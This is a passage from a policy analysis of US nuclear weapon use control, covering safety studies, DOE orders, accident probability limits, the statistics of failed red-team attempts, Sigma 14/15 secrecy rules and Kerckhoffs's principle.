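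A senior steering committee manages the studies. Its chairs are the program manager for the weapon system and the chief of weapons safety at the Air Force Safety Center. The members come from:

- the Air Force's combat, materiel and strike commands;
- the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff and Strategic Command;
- the Navy;
- the National Nuclear Security Administration;
- the National Security Agency.

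A working group of technical experts reports to the committee. The working group has a study team of specialists in fields such as software, physical security and cybersecurity.

New systems and major modifications call for a study. The team should begin as soon as a design emerges, and no later than the preliminary design review, so that engineers can still act on its findings. For systems already in service, the committee decides when an old report is out of date and whether a modification warrants a new one. According to the instruction, the lack of a satisfactory report may delay deployment or leave vulnerabilities in place.

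The Air Force may hire a contractor to do the study, but not the system's prime contractor or any subcontractor or supplier of the parts under study. Bidders cannot see earlier studies, although the winner may ask for them. These rules set clear tests of independence from the weapon's builder, but the study is less independent of the buyer. The command that procures or modifies the weapon conducts the study or hires the contractor, and keeps the master copy of the report. Its program manager also co-chairs the committee that decides whether a modification needs a study. Probably the most important safeguard is that the other co-chair comes from the safety center, which does not buy weapons.

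A threat mitigation program follows the study. Analysts rate each scenario by whether it is technically feasible and whether the attacker could finish without anyone intervening. They then estimate how much each remedy would reduce the risk and what it would cost. The Air Force concedes that removing a threat completely is rarely feasible or affordable. The program produces a ranked list of remedies, but the program manager has to pay for them separately, so even a good study can leave a known weakness unfixed for lack of money.

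The results go to the Air Force's safety study group, which uses them to propose safety rules and changes to the system. The safety center's chief of weapons safety also chairs this group. That makes the group likely to understand the findings, but less likely to question how the analysts reached them.

Anyone who reads the studies is permanently barred from serving on a two-person team that operates or maintains an assembled weapon system. This is how the Air Force tries to keep detailed knowledge of the weaknesses away from people with hands-on access.

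### Safety rules and the Secretary of Defense

Safety rules are the main practical product of a study. General rules covered every weapon, while specific rules dealt with the features of one system. In 1996 the general rules included the two-man rule and required each of the two people to be able to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized step. They also forbade crews to use real weapons for training.

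The study group drafted the rules, and the service turned the draft into a formal proposal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff consulted all the services and made a recommendation. The Pentagon's nuclear office sought the Energy Department's views and made its own recommendation. The Secretary of Defense then decided whether to approve the rules. No service could accept custody of a weapon until the rules for that weapon were in effect. A service could add stricter limits but could not change the approved rules on its own.

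The secretary's approval held only if the system's description and safety features stayed substantially the same as those the study group had examined. This condition guarded against a common problem with certification, where a product changes after it is tested.

In urgent cases the secretary could grant interim approval for up to six months, and the Energy Department then had seven days to respond. Interim rules allowed a service to receive, store, move and deploy weapons, but not to use them in exercises, or to conduct other operations with them except on a valid order. In an emergency, crews could depart from the rules, but they still needed a properly authenticated order to expend a weapon or hand one to allied forces.

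The Energy Department could object to a rule but could not veto it. The Department of Energy (2009) set out how to resolve disagreements over joint surety work. Staff on both sides tried first, then the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, and finally the Nuclear Weapons Council or its safety committee. The "dual-agency judgment" in the department's orders therefore means that the Energy Department has a vote in the study group, a chance to comment on the rules and a right of appeal to a joint council. A single official from the department that would use the weapon gives the rules final approval.

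### What unit inspections test

To check that units followed the rules, the military services inspected each nuclear unit at least every 18 months, and the Defense Nuclear Agency inspected each one every four to five years. Inspectors examined administration, technical work, tools, storage, security, safety, supply, transport and the personnel screening program. Commanders used the results to certify units for nuclear work.

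In 1989 the Defense Nuclear Agency inspected 75 units and rated 92 percent of them satisfactory, according to a report to the president from the Department of Defense and Department of Energy. The departments wrote that the rate was consistent with earlier years, but did not say what the other six units had done wrong. The military had 394 nuclear-capable units at the end of the year, down from 488 a year earlier, so the agency had inspected roughly one in five.

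The figure is evidence of whether units followed procedures, but it is little evidence of how well a lock would resist an attack. The inspectors did not act as an adversary with a captured weapon, and the 1996 manual did not list use control as a separate subject for them to inspect. Certification inspections used real weapons only if they were already due for maintenance or testing at about the same time, and otherwise used training weapons. That was sensible, since nobody should handle a live warhead solely for an inspection. But a crew's good work on a training weapon cannot reveal a defective or altered part in the real weapon it guards.

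A satisfactory rating also reflects only how a unit performs when it knows inspectors are present. The services reduced this problem with minimum-notice inspections, but even these cannot show how a crew would behave in a crisis.

### Stockpile surveillance and subversion

Stockpile surveillance addresses the question of altered parts. U.S. Department of Energy Order 452.1G requires routine examination and testing of stockpile weapons and components, including use-control components. The results must inform both the design of new weapons and the care of old ones.

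Flight tests are one way to find out whether a weapon would work when properly ordered. In the program that the Department of Defense described in 1996, a test assembly could contain real arming and firing components and was meant to behave like a weapon in every respect except the nuclear detonation. This created a risk that someone might put a live warhead into a test unit by mistake. Technicians therefore used three methods together: they checked tamper-evident seals, compared physical and electrical features that distinguish a test assembly from a weapon, and took radiation measurements as close to the test as practical.

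Most surveillance looks for aging and manufacturing defects. The U.S. Department of Energy's Order 452.4E also requires checks that use-control devices meet their requirements and that nobody has altered them. An altered device can still pass the first check, because a competent saboteur would leave it working normally until the sabotage was meant to take effect.

An adversary might also interfere before the weapon exists, by corrupting a component at a supplier or a test machine at a plant. The department's Nuclear Enterprise Assurance program is meant to prevent, detect and limit this kind of subversion throughout a weapon's life. The order requires:

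- protection of the supply chain against components with malicious content;
- cybersecurity in design, coding, purchasing and production;
- cooperation with other agencies on threats and the vetting of suppliers;
- assessments of whether weapons, related systems or codes have been corrupted.

The department must also evaluate documentary evidence that its weapons are free of subversion. This is hard to prove because records can show that people did the required checks, but not that the checks would have caught a skilled adversary. A steering group of senior officials, which includes the department's intelligence office, oversees the program. If the group cannot agree, the decision goes to the head of Stockpile Management, the office that looks after existing weapons.

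The department must periodically review the risks of deliberate unauthorized use and of denial of authorized use, and assess its controls against new threats and technology. Evaluators look for ways someone could use ordinary work on a weapon to do harm. At sites that assemble or dismantle weapons, they examine the processes, testers, tools and buildings. At other sites, they examine component designs and production.

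### Dismantlement

The military's safety rules still apply to a retired weapon until the Energy Department takes custody of it. The department's Office of Secure Transportation moves the weapon and must assess its own controls against deliberate unauthorized acts during transport.

Taking a weapon apart means removing the devices that protect it, but Order 452.4E requires use-control features to stay in place until the latest practicable point. A nuclear explosive safety study group, the department's counterpart to the military's groups, decides whether the planned measures meet the accident standards. A field manager then authorizes the operation. If the plan lacks the second independent safeguard but achieves adequate safety in another way, the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security makes the decision.

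A contractor who judges that an operation lacks adequate nuclear explosive safety has the authority and responsibility to disallow it. The U.S. Department of Energy states no such authority for use control. Its study groups are required to examine use-control measures only to see whether they make an accident more likely. Separate evaluations under Order 452.4E and the field manager's audits cover whether those measures would stop a malicious insider. The audits must be based on "competent, independent reviews", and the manager must keep a record of each review, its conclusions and the department's response.

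### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Order 452.4E replaced a version that the U.S. Department of Energy had issued on May 20, 2024. The duties are mostly the same in both versions, which differ mainly in the details.

| Subject | May 2024 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use-control features during assembly and disassembly | In place from the earliest to the latest "possible" point | In place from the earliest to the latest "practicable" point, with the choice documented |
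| Conflicts between safety, security and use control | Evaluate harmful effects | Evaluate them and document the tradeoffs |
| Weakened use-control measures | Prevent degradation | Also plan a response and compensating controls where applicable |
| Threat for contractors' evaluations | Linked to the classified Design Basis Threat | No explicit link in the evaluation requirements |
| Field office without qualified reviewers | May ask Stockpile Management for help | No such provision |
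| Deliberate unauthorized use | Includes an explosive reaction that could lead to an unauthorized nuclear detonation | Only an unauthorized nuclear detonation or theft |

The changes loosen some requirements and tighten others. "Practicable" gives planners more room than "possible", but they now have to write down their reasoning, which an auditor can challenge. The department also dropped a sentence favoring delay that is built into the design or needs no human intervention. This omission is surprising because built-in delay is the chief advantage of a lock over a guard, although the order still requires research on better devices.

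The public text of the 2026 order no longer requires contractors to use the Design Basis Threat, which describes the attackers that the department's sites must be ready to face. This could be the most important change, because an evaluation against a vague threat can reach almost any conclusion. The order still lists the document as a reference and requires evaluators to consider credible threats, so contractors may continue to use it.

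Stockpile Management, which oversees the use-control program, no longer offers to lend experts to field offices that have none. Its experts would have known the subject, but they would have been checking their own program. Without them, the audits may be more independent, but they may also be less competent, and the order requires both independence and competence.

### One office, three duties

The clearest weakness in independence appears in both versions of the U.S. Department of Energy's order. The head of Stockpile Management directs assessments of how effective use-control features are, manages the periodic reviews of deliberate unauthorized use, and also accepts risk on behalf of Defense Programs.

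An official in this position has a reason to prefer favorable results, because a serious finding can delay a refurbishment or force the office to spend money it had planned to use elsewhere. Whoever directs an assessment can make such a finding less likely without suppressing anything, by influencing the assessment's scope, its timing or the attacker it assumes, and may do so with good intentions. No public evidence shows that this has happened, but the results are secret, so the lack of evidence is not very reassuring.

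There is a reasonable case for the arrangement. Somebody has to be accountable for the remaining risk, and that person should understand the findings and have the authority to act on them. An assessor with no responsibility for the stockpile might demand protection that made weapons unreliable. The risk that the office accepts also extends well beyond use control, to the whole development of new and modified weapons.

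Others also review these weapons. Field managers conduct audits, the military's study groups include voting members from outside the Energy Department, and a separate departmental program provides independent oversight of security and other critical functions. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, a supplemental directive also requires independent evaluations of whether work on nuclear explosives meets the use-control standard. These checks are useful, but the field managers belong to the same agency as Stockpile Management, and the military's groups depend on the Energy Department to explain the warhead.

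For accident safety, the department's Chief of Defense Nuclear Safety must agree to any change in the explosive-safety requirements and oversees the evaluation process independently of the program office. Neither of the 2026 orders names an equivalent official for use control. The orders also don't define "independent", whereas the 1996 manual and the Air Force's contracting rule both specify who is too close to a system to judge it. Having an outside official receive the full assessments before Stockpile Management accepts the risk would solve much of the problem without making any secret public.

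The joint procedure for assessing use control may also need attention. Both the 2024 and 2026 versions of the order cite a procedure dated January 28, 1981, and neither lists a newer one. That procedure was eight years old when the departments admitted in 1989 that they lacked an accepted method.

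## How much a failed break-in attempt proves

Reviewers express a nuclear weapon's protection against accidents as a probability, but they have to describe its protection against attackers differently. U.S. Department of Energy Order 452.1G limits the chance of an unintended nuclear detonation to one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident. Both limits apply before the weapon receives the inputs that enable it to work. A further limit of one in a million covers the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT if the high explosive goes off at a single point.

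The order relies on classified delay times for use control. The U.S. Department of Energy defines delay as the effect of anything, from paperwork to guards to technical devices, that keeps an adversary from reaching a weapon or completing a malevolent act. A delay time applies only to a particular attacker with particular knowledge and tools.

An unauthorized act falls under the safety requirements if the person meant no harm, and under the use-control requirements if the act was deliberate and malevolent. The department concedes that the word "prevent" implies absolute assurance, which nobody can guarantee. For accidents, though, it specifies how close a design must come.

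### The Walske letter

The accident limits come from a letter of March 14, 1968. Carl Walske, chair of the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, sent Brigadier General Edward Giller of the Atomic Energy Commission standard paragraphs for the requirements of future bombs and warheads. *Turning Point* (Ullrich, 2017) reproduces the text for bombs, which has the same one-in-a-billion and one-in-a-million limits as the 2026 order. Walske added a looser limit of one in a thousand after the bomb had received its pre-arming signal, when a premature detonation would endanger the aircraft that dropped it.

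He was trying to clear up confusion about what the risk figures meant. Weaver writes in *One in a Million, Given the Accident* that some agencies calculated the chance of a detonation assuming an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident itself. It was also unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or the whole stockpile, or to a year or a lifetime. A typical requirement of the time was "one in a million". If that applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would carry a national risk of about one in a hundred, which no official could have defended. At one in a billion per weapon, the risk for the same stockpile would be one in 100,000.

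Walske's limits cover detonations caused by malfunctioning components, "in the absence of any input signals except for specified signals" such as those for monitoring. They therefore don't cover a detonation caused by someone deliberately feeding other signals into the weapon.

### How engineers support the accident limits

Walske expected the new standards to add nothing to the time or cost of developing a weapon. Sandia set up a safety department the same year, and its engineers soon concluded that existing methods could not measure such small probabilities. Weaver explains that too few weapons had been in accidents to support any statistics, and that the range of possible accidents was too wide to test.

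The engineers studied instead how parts behave in fires and crashes, and found that some of their basic assumptions were wrong. They filled a room with burned circuit boards to show managers and visiting officials. Wires from opposite sides of a warhead could come into contact, and melting boards could make connections that nobody had designed. Within two years Sandia had a new approach, which rests on three principles:

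- Isolation: barriers keep electrical and other energy away from the parts that could start a detonation.
- Incompatibility: the signal that opens a way through the barriers is a complex pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce.
- Inoperability: if heat or another stress is going to destroy the barriers, a part that the weapon needs fails first, and fails permanently.

These principles let an engineer predict a safe response without predicting the accident. A part that melts at a temperature well below the one at which the barrier fails will melt in any fire hot enough to make the barrier fail, whatever started the fire.

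The safety figures come from multiplying the failure rates of separate subsystems. Brewer (2018), in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*, describes three safety subsystems, each credited with failing no more than one time in a thousand. In normal conditions all three would have to fail, which gives one in a billion. One of them is intended only for normal conditions, so only the other two count in an accident, which gives one in a million.

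Sandia cannot prove even the one-in-a-thousand figures by testing. Brewer calculates that about 700 tests without a failure would give only 50 percent confidence in one subsystem, and only for one set of conditions. Sandia therefore "asserts" that a design meets the requirement, based on basic physics and chemistry, limited testing, quality control and expert judgment. The one-in-a-million figure is the conclusion of this engineering argument, and tests can expose a mistake in the argument but cannot replace it.

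Engineers may multiply the layers' failure probabilities only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons, and that assumption is the weak point of the argument. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs. The breakup and fall damaged or operated three of the four safety mechanisms on one bomb, as Weaver recounts from a memo by the Sandia engineer Parker Jones. Multiplying four small probabilities would have given a badly wrong answer, because one event acted on several mechanisms. Sandia now tries to avoid this by giving the layers different materials, operating principles and even design teams, and by having separate reviewers look for hidden connections between the layers.

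### What a run of failures shows

Suppose an evaluator has no such argument about a lock and knows only that *n* attempts to open it have failed. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance of success, *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is high, a long run of failures is unlikely. By the usual convention, the evaluator rules out any value of *p* that would have produced such a run less than 5 percent of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound:

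*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Independent attempts, all failed | Highest chance of success not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95 percent |
| 2 | 78 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent |
| 59 | 5 percent |
| 299 | 1 percent |
| About 3,000 | One in a thousand |
| About 3 million | One in a million |

For long runs the bound is close to 3 divided by *n*, which explains the last two rows. The first row means that a single failed attempt is compatible with almost any lock, including a very bad one, not that the lock is 95 percent likely to open. The National Security Agency made one such failed attempt on the first PAL switch, and John Kane then recovered the code.

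The same calculation shows why a clean accident record cannot prove that the weapons met the safety limits. Weaver counts more than 35 accidents and incidents involving American weapons from 1950 to 1960, none of which caused a nuclear detonation. Even if every one had been a fair test, 35 would rule out only a chance of detonation above about 8 percent per event. Most were not fair tests, because the early weapons had removable cores.

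The formula works well when an inspector draws random samples from a large batch of identical parts, including AI chips, because its assumptions roughly hold there. It also works for one narrow part of a lock's protection, its resistance to guessing. A random six-digit code has a million possible values, so one guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, and testers can calculate this without making three million failed attempts. But the calculation doesn't cover attacks on the mechanism, such as Kane's.

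An evaluator may have good reasons to trust a lock before anyone attacks it. A few failed attempts will then strengthen that trust, but it still comes mainly from the earlier reasons, so a skeptic should ask to see those.

### Why attackers do not fit the formula

An attacker looks for a device's weakest point, so a failure that would be rare in an accident can be likely in an attack. Suppose a device fails only under one unusual condition, which a crash would produce one time in a thousand. A safety engineer can fairly count that rarity as protection, but an attacker who learns of the condition will create it on purpose. Similarly, layers of protection that fail independently in a fire may not do so in an attack, because the attacker can study all of them and plan for each.

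Attackers can also learn how the mechanism works from a failed attempt, which raises their chance of success on the next one, so that chance doesn't stay fixed at the formula's single *p*. Ten failures by one engineer over a year may mean that he is getting close. It is also unclear what counts as an attempt, since two weeks in a laboratory could be one attempt or one for each idea the team had.

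Using ten engineers helps less than it seems to if they trained together and use the same instruments, because if one overlooks an approach, the others are likely to overlook it too. If their ten attempts are worth only two independent ones, the bound rises from 26 percent to 78 percent. In the extreme case, where all ten overlook the same approaches, the last nine attempts add no evidence.

Differences in skill cause a subtler problem. Suppose that one attacker in a hundred can always open a lock and the other 99 never can. If a laboratory picks 59 attackers at random, there is a 55 percent chance that all of them will fail. If they do, the laboratory will conclude that the average attacker has less than a 5 percent chance of opening the lock, and it will be right, since the true average is 1 percent. But a foreign government would look for the one attacker in a hundred who can always open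 the lock, rather than send an average one.

Failed break-in attempts also prove less as time passes. A lock that resisted the instruments of one decade may not resist those of the next, and once somebody finds and shares a method, people with far less skill can use it. If designers change the lock, even to fix a flaw, the earlier attempts strictly no longer count, because they were made against a different device.

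Statisticians can build models that account for attackers' learning, shared training and unequal skill. These models need figures for how fast attackers learn and how many are exceptional, but nobody has those figures for nuclear locks. Any probability a model produced would therefore depend mostly on the modeler's assumptions about the enemy.

There is still a strong case for some kind of number, because officials have to choose between designs and decide which weapons to improve first, and phrases such as "adequate protection" don't help them much. Delay times are a sensible compromise because a tester can observe how long a given team works without success. If a team fails for two weeks, the delay against that team, given what it knew at the start, was at least two weeks. But a real adversary might practice beforehand and bring finished tools, so a test that counts preparation as part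 of the delay will overstate the time available to recover a stolen weapon.

### The search for an accepted method

Sandia had no specification to test against in 1963. The earliest joint method in the public record is a set of procedures for assessing use control, dated January 28, 1981. The Energy Department's current order still cites the procedures by title and date but does not describe them.

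They evidently did not settle the matter. The U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy told the president in their report for 1987 that the Pentagon was writing a comprehensive use-control policy, which would provide a means of continuing assessment. Two years later the draft was still under review, and in their report for 1989 the two departments still saw a need for "a generally accepted methodology for use control evaluation". For safety, by contrast, they had numerical design criteria for each weapon.

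The Pentagon's nuclear office, the Energy Department and a joint group of project officers had begun looking for a method that could "systematically assess all types of use control measures", which included operating procedures and safety rules as well as devices. Their search does not show that nobody knew how to test a PAL. Sandia may have had good ways of attacking a switch but no way to compare the switch with a rule that two people must be present. That comparison mattered a great deal for the many weapons that had no use-control device.

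The U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy do not appear to have announced that they found a way to measure protection. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of its manual on weapon safety, defines use control by its purpose. The Department of Energy (1997), in an order since replaced, required all its nuclear explosive operations to meet use-control standards. Neither the definition nor the requirement gives an evaluator a way to measure it.

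The 1981 procedures stayed in use, at least as a reference. The U.S. Department of Energy (1999) cited them in a manual on protecting use-control information. The department later replaced that manual's successor with an order, *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2010). In the order, it called the procedures a joint agreement and said that "updated copies" were available from its surety office. The procedures may therefore have changed a good deal since 1981, even though they kept their original date. The order also mentions a Use Control Effectiveness Committee, which helped sites decide which information belonged in the restricted categories.

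A working method may well exist in secret. The classified delay times suggest that it does, since a threshold is of little use unless somebody can tell whether a design meets it. Public evidence shows that the departments had no generally accepted method in 1989, but not whether or when they later agreed on one.

### What a red team can establish

A single success by a red team proves that the lock has a flaw and can be opened, however many people failed before. How serious the flaw is depends on the conditions of the test. A team that needed complete drawings, several spare devices and an undisturbed laboratory has found a flaw for the designers to fix, but an intruder might not be able to exploit it before the guards arrived.

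A failed break-in attempt shows at most that specific people, with a specific amount of time and access, found no way in. It still makes an easy flaw less likely, particularly if the team has broken similar devices before. An evaluator usually learns more by adding a second team with a different background than by extending the first team's contract, because the new people are less likely to share the first team's blind spots.

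To go beyond that, an evaluator needs an argument about the design. The U.S. Department of Energy requires research into technologies that would make unauthorized use of a weapon impossible without remanufacturing it. If designers achieved this, an evaluator could use physics and engineering to help estimate what facilities and skills remanufacture would take, and would rely much less on how many people had tried and failed to break in. The department lists this as a research goal, which suggests that at least some current weapons don't meet it.

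How much a failed break-in attempt proves depends a good deal on how the team reports it. A useful report lists the version of the device, who attacked it, what they knew beforehand, which tools and samples they had, and how long they worked. It also records why they stopped, because a team that ran out of ideas has given stronger evidence than one that ran out of time while pursuing a promising approach. Without those details, readers can't tell whether "no flaw found" describes a year's work by specialists or an afternoon's work by beginners.

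## Who may see the findings

A test report with that much detail is also almost a set of instructions for an attacker. The Energy Department therefore restricts such reports more tightly than most other nuclear weapon secrets, and few people can question one.

### Sigma 14 and Sigma 15

In June 1994 the U.S. Department of Energy divided what it had called "sensitive use control information" into two categories. Sigma 14 covers the vulnerabilities of nuclear weapons, and Sigma 15 covers the design and function of use-control systems. According to the department's 1999 manual, the division let it set stricter rules for vulnerabilities. At that time Sigma 14 covered only weaknesses that could lead to an unauthorized detonation. By 2010 it also covered ways to deny authorized use, so a method of jamming a lock had the same protection as a method of opening it.

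The Department of Energy once had more than a dozen Sigma categories. Its *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026) leaves only three active: Sigma 14, Sigma 15 and Sigma 20, which concerns improvised nuclear devices. It abolished Sigma 18, which had covered complete weapon designs. Those designs are still classified, but unlike weaknesses in locks, they no longer have their own need-to-know category.

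When a blackhat at Sandia finds a way past a device, the 1999 manual normally leaves it to the laboratory that designed the device and the site's use control coordinator to decide together whether the finding would significantly help an adversary. The site then records the document describing the finding in a tracking system, stores it apart from other papers and counts it in an annual inventory. If the team built temporary equipment that reveals the weakness, it must dismantle the equipment as soon as possible after the exercise. Dismantling it protects the secret, but anyone who later doubts the result must rebuild the equipment or rely on the written account.

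A colleague who wants to read the finding needs a high-level clearance, a personal authorization for Sigma 14 and a need to know. The Department of Energy's *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2011) ruled out authorizations for a whole division or for all engineers. In 1999, even senior officials whose badges gave them unlimited access needed separate approval for Sigma 14 and 15.

A person has a "need to know" when whoever is responsible for the information judges that the person needs it for an official job. An engineer who suspects that a colleague's lock is weak may therefore have to persuade that colleague's organization to show her the evidence.

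The U.S. Department of Energy added conditions in its 2010 order. An authorization lasted at most a year but could be renewed. People who held one were subject to counterintelligence evaluations, including random polygraph examinations, and anyone who refused lost access. Mishandling the information could bring a civil penalty under the Atomic Energy Act, and each Sigma 14 document carried a warning of administrative and criminal sanctions. If information was accidentally disclosed to someone who had the right clearance but no Sigma authorization, the coordinator could decide that the disclosure was not reportable, in which case a memorandum in the file was enough.

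The U.S. Department of Energy's Order 452.7A has set the rules since August 5, 2026. It is shorter than the 2010 order and leaves more to local procedures. Site coordinators still approve access. A person must show a general need to know to receive a Sigma authorization, and then a specific need to know for each piece of information. An engineer who works on one weapon's lock therefore cannot browse the weaknesses of other weapons' locks.

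The new order contains neither the one-year limit nor a penalty clause. Breaches can still be punished, because the penalties come from a statute and a federal regulation, which the department still cites in its companion order on weapon data.

### Access from outside the department

The armed services hold the weapons, but the Energy Department limits what they learn about the locks. The 2010 order required designers to hide Sigma 15 features from military personnel during normal handling and maintenance. The department could permanently give the military only training equipment that revealed no Sigma 14 information and no more Sigma 15 information than operations required. The department also keeps all Sigma data off SIPRNet, a classified government computer network.

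Pentagon staff could read either category only for a specific purpose, and only with approval from both the Pentagon's nuclear office and the Energy Department. The two departments could agree to give certain posts continuing access. The Energy Department's program coordinator or, in 1999, its headquarters had to approve any release of Sigma 14 information outside the department. The department wrote in the 1999 manual that such releases were rare.

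The 2026 order provides for coordinators at participating organizations outside the department and lets them approve access. This may make it easier for another agency to bring in a reviewer, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to see any findings.

Members of Congress could evidently receive access under the older rules, because the 2010 order exempted them from the training that most other outsiders had to complete. The 2011 order put a department official in charge of the procedures for giving access to Congress, the federal courts, state, local and tribal governments, and foreign nationals. The 2026 orders do not repeat the exemption or the list. Each authorization covers only one person, so a member's technical adviser would need one too. A member who read a worrying finding could question officials in private, but could not tell voters about it or ask an uncleared engineer for a second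 opinion.

An allied government faces a further obstacle because foreign nationals may see nuclear weapon data only under an agreement for cooperation and after the legal determinations that the Atomic Energy Act requires. The public rules do not show whether any agreement covers information about weaknesses in American weapons stored on an ally's territory.

### The annual report to the president

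Findings can also reach the president in summary form. At the president's request, the two departments began reporting jointly on nuclear weapons surety, starting with a report for 1980. In a White House memorandum approving the report for 1986, Ronald Reagan called it "a prime vehicle for informing me" about safety and security issues. He also expected to learn of deficiencies from it.

The annual surety report from the Departments of Defense and Energy was a slow way to inform the president. Reagan wanted to review the report for 1987 by April 30, 1988. The Secretary of Energy signed the covering memorandum of that report, the *Joint DoD/DOE Annual Nuclear Weapons Surety Report* (1988), on July 15, although the White House may have received a draft earlier. The report for 1988 is dated September 1989, after Reagan had left office.

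The president also learned about weaknesses from organizations that had a stake in the reports, because they had designed, built and deployed the weapons. Energy Department offices that worked on nuclear weapons prepared the reports for 1986 and 1988, and Sandia supplied material for the annual reports too, according to Stevens. The Nuclear Weapons Council, whose three members were the Pentagon's research chief, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior Energy Department official, reviewed the report for 1988. In that report, the Defense and Energy Departments told the president that they had no significant disagreements about safety, security and control. These organizations did report some problems, including the lack of an accepted method for evaluating use control.

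The declassified copies reveal more about activity than about results. In their report for 1985, the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy counted 19 safety studies and 13 operational reviews. They also noted that the threat of deliberate unauthorized launch was becoming more sophisticated, but the public text does not explain how. The departments had changed the safety rules for the Pershing II missile to better protect against such a launch.

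The report for 1988 gives more detail about the locks. PALs in Categories A and B had ten thousand possible codes, while Category D had a million and limited the number of attempts. The departments described combination locks as "much more vulnerable to defeat" than Category D or F PALs. Censors blanked out the text around these statements and passages in the entries for individual weapons, citing the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for information that another law protects.

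The report for 1989 by the U.S. Department of Defense and U.S. Department of Energy has two charts of trends in use-control features, but both are blank in the public copy, so readers cannot see what share of the stockpile had a PAL. The public text of these reports gives no results of attacks on a PAL, and outsiders cannot tell whether the president's copy includes any.

| Information | Citizen | Member of Congress | Allied government |
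|---|---|---|---|
| Access rules | The published orders | The published orders, and classified guidance if cleared for it | The published orders |
| Annual surety reports | Censored copies, years later | Full copies if the executive branch provides them | Censored copies, and whatever else the United States may lawfully share |
| Lock designs (Sigma 15) | PAL categories and a few general features | Details, with a personal authorization | Details only if an agreement allows it |
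| Weaknesses (Sigma 14) | Broad comparisons between types of lock | Specific findings, with a personal authorization | Specific findings only if an agreement allows it |

### The argument over secrecy

The W33, an artillery shell with a combination lock, illustrates the case for secrecy. The Pentagon completed a special study of the shell in 1986 and asked the Energy Department what better use control would cost, according to that year's report by the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy. In 1988 the departments had the estimate and expected to choose an upgrade the following year. The W33 still had a combination lock in the table for 1989.

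If someone had published a way to defeat that lock in 1986, the Army would have had to guard shells with a publicly known weakness for at least three years. A software company can often repair a flaw in days, but a weapons laboratory has to design a new part, a plant has to build it, and crews have to install it in every weapon. Aircraft can take even longer to change. In 1988 the departments set a target of 2000 for equipping all American nuclear-capable tactical aircraft to send the safety signal that the F-4 could not send.

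The same delay can also be an argument against secrecy. Nobody outside the program could ask why the shell still had its old lock, or whether guards were adequate in the meantime. Public pressure might have sped up the work, or it might have had no effect, because the departments had many older weapons to improve and a limited budget.

Secrecy also reduces the number of people who might notice a mistake. Only people with permission can question a designer's claim that a lock is strong. Officials also have more incentive to withhold information than to release it, because disclosing too much may bring a penalty, while Order 452.7A has no penalty for restricting a document unnecessarily. Cleared review panels can supply some of the missing criticism, but the public still has to trust their conclusions.

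Stevens encountered both too much disclosure and too little. He criticized military manuals and courses for describing how warhead circuits worked. Yet when he was coordinating a safety report for the laboratories, he knew little about PALs because their developers shared the technology with so few people. The developers may have had good reason to keep the group small while PALs were new, but PALs can conflict with safety devices, so a safety engineer had a strong claim to know about them.

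Even the unclassified version of Stevens's history could not go to anyone outside Sandia, government agencies and their contractors without special approval.

The argument for secrecy is strongest for methods of attack, which are the subject of much of the dispute. It is weaker for facts such as whether an independent team tested a lock, how long the team worked and whether it had the drawings. Officials could publish some of these facts without teaching anyone how to open a weapon.

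Even a verdict released without details can be dangerous, though. A reader who combines the departments' remark about combination locks with the 1989 table can identify the W33 and W48 shells as less well protected than many other weapons. This is harmless now that the Army has no nuclear artillery, but in 1989 a thief could have used it to decide which weapons to look for.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

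In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captured the system. The modern form of his principle, well known in cryptography, is that a system should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key. A system's design is hard to keep secret because many people have to know how it works, and one of them may talk. Users can also replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing a whole system may take years.

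The principle applies well to a PAL's code, which is a key in this sense. Knowing the published facts about Category D does not help a thief much, because he still has to guess the right code in a few tries.

The principle is harder to apply to the mechanism. An encrypted message is useless to a thief who lacks the key and cannot break the cipher, even if he knows how the cipher works. Someone who steals a nuclear weapon has both the lock and everything it protects, and he does not need the code if he can defeat the switch. Knowing the design would save him time, which matters because the owners are trying to recover the weapon.

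The department's categories suggest that its locks do not fully meet Kerckhoffs's standard. It created Sigma 14 and 15 for information that would significantly help an adversary, and Sigma 15 consists largely of design information. If every lock were just as strong against someone who had the drawings, the department would have much less reason to keep Sigma 15. It also says that not all use-control design information is Sigma 15, so it evidently considers some details safe to share with a wider group of cleared people.

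Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to assume that the enemy has the drawings, and that is sound advice for a weapon lock too. It does not require publication, although it is sometimes taken as an argument for publishing every design. In 1988 the Pentagon had 82,736 people in its reliability program for nuclear duties, and it permanently removed 2,294 of them that year. Most of those removed were no security threat, and few people in the program would have seen Sigma 14 documents. But many worked close to the weapons, and it would be unwise to assume that none of them could ever help a thief.

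Evaluators can apply the principle without publishing anything. They could give one blackhat team the full drawings and a comparable team only what an outsider might know, then compare how long each takes to defeat the lock. The lock depends little on secrecy if the times are similar. If the informed team is much faster, a single spy could remove most of the protection by leaking the drawings, so officials should not count on the slower team's time.

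The department set a research goal of a weapon that nobody could misuse without remanufacturing it. Such a weapon would come close to Kerckhoffs's standard, because a thief with every drawing would still need a factory to misuse it.

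## How the system handled bad news, and what cleared outsiders added

Few people could read the findings, so much depended on how those people responded to bad news. Several cases are public, but most concern accidents rather than locks. The public record on use control is thinner, partly because the organizations involved withheld results even from each other. Between 1975 and 1977, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran a study of the stockpile that came to focus on use control. A Sandia engineer worked on it full time by invitation, but according to Stevens, neither Sandia nor the civilian agency that oversaw it ever received the results.

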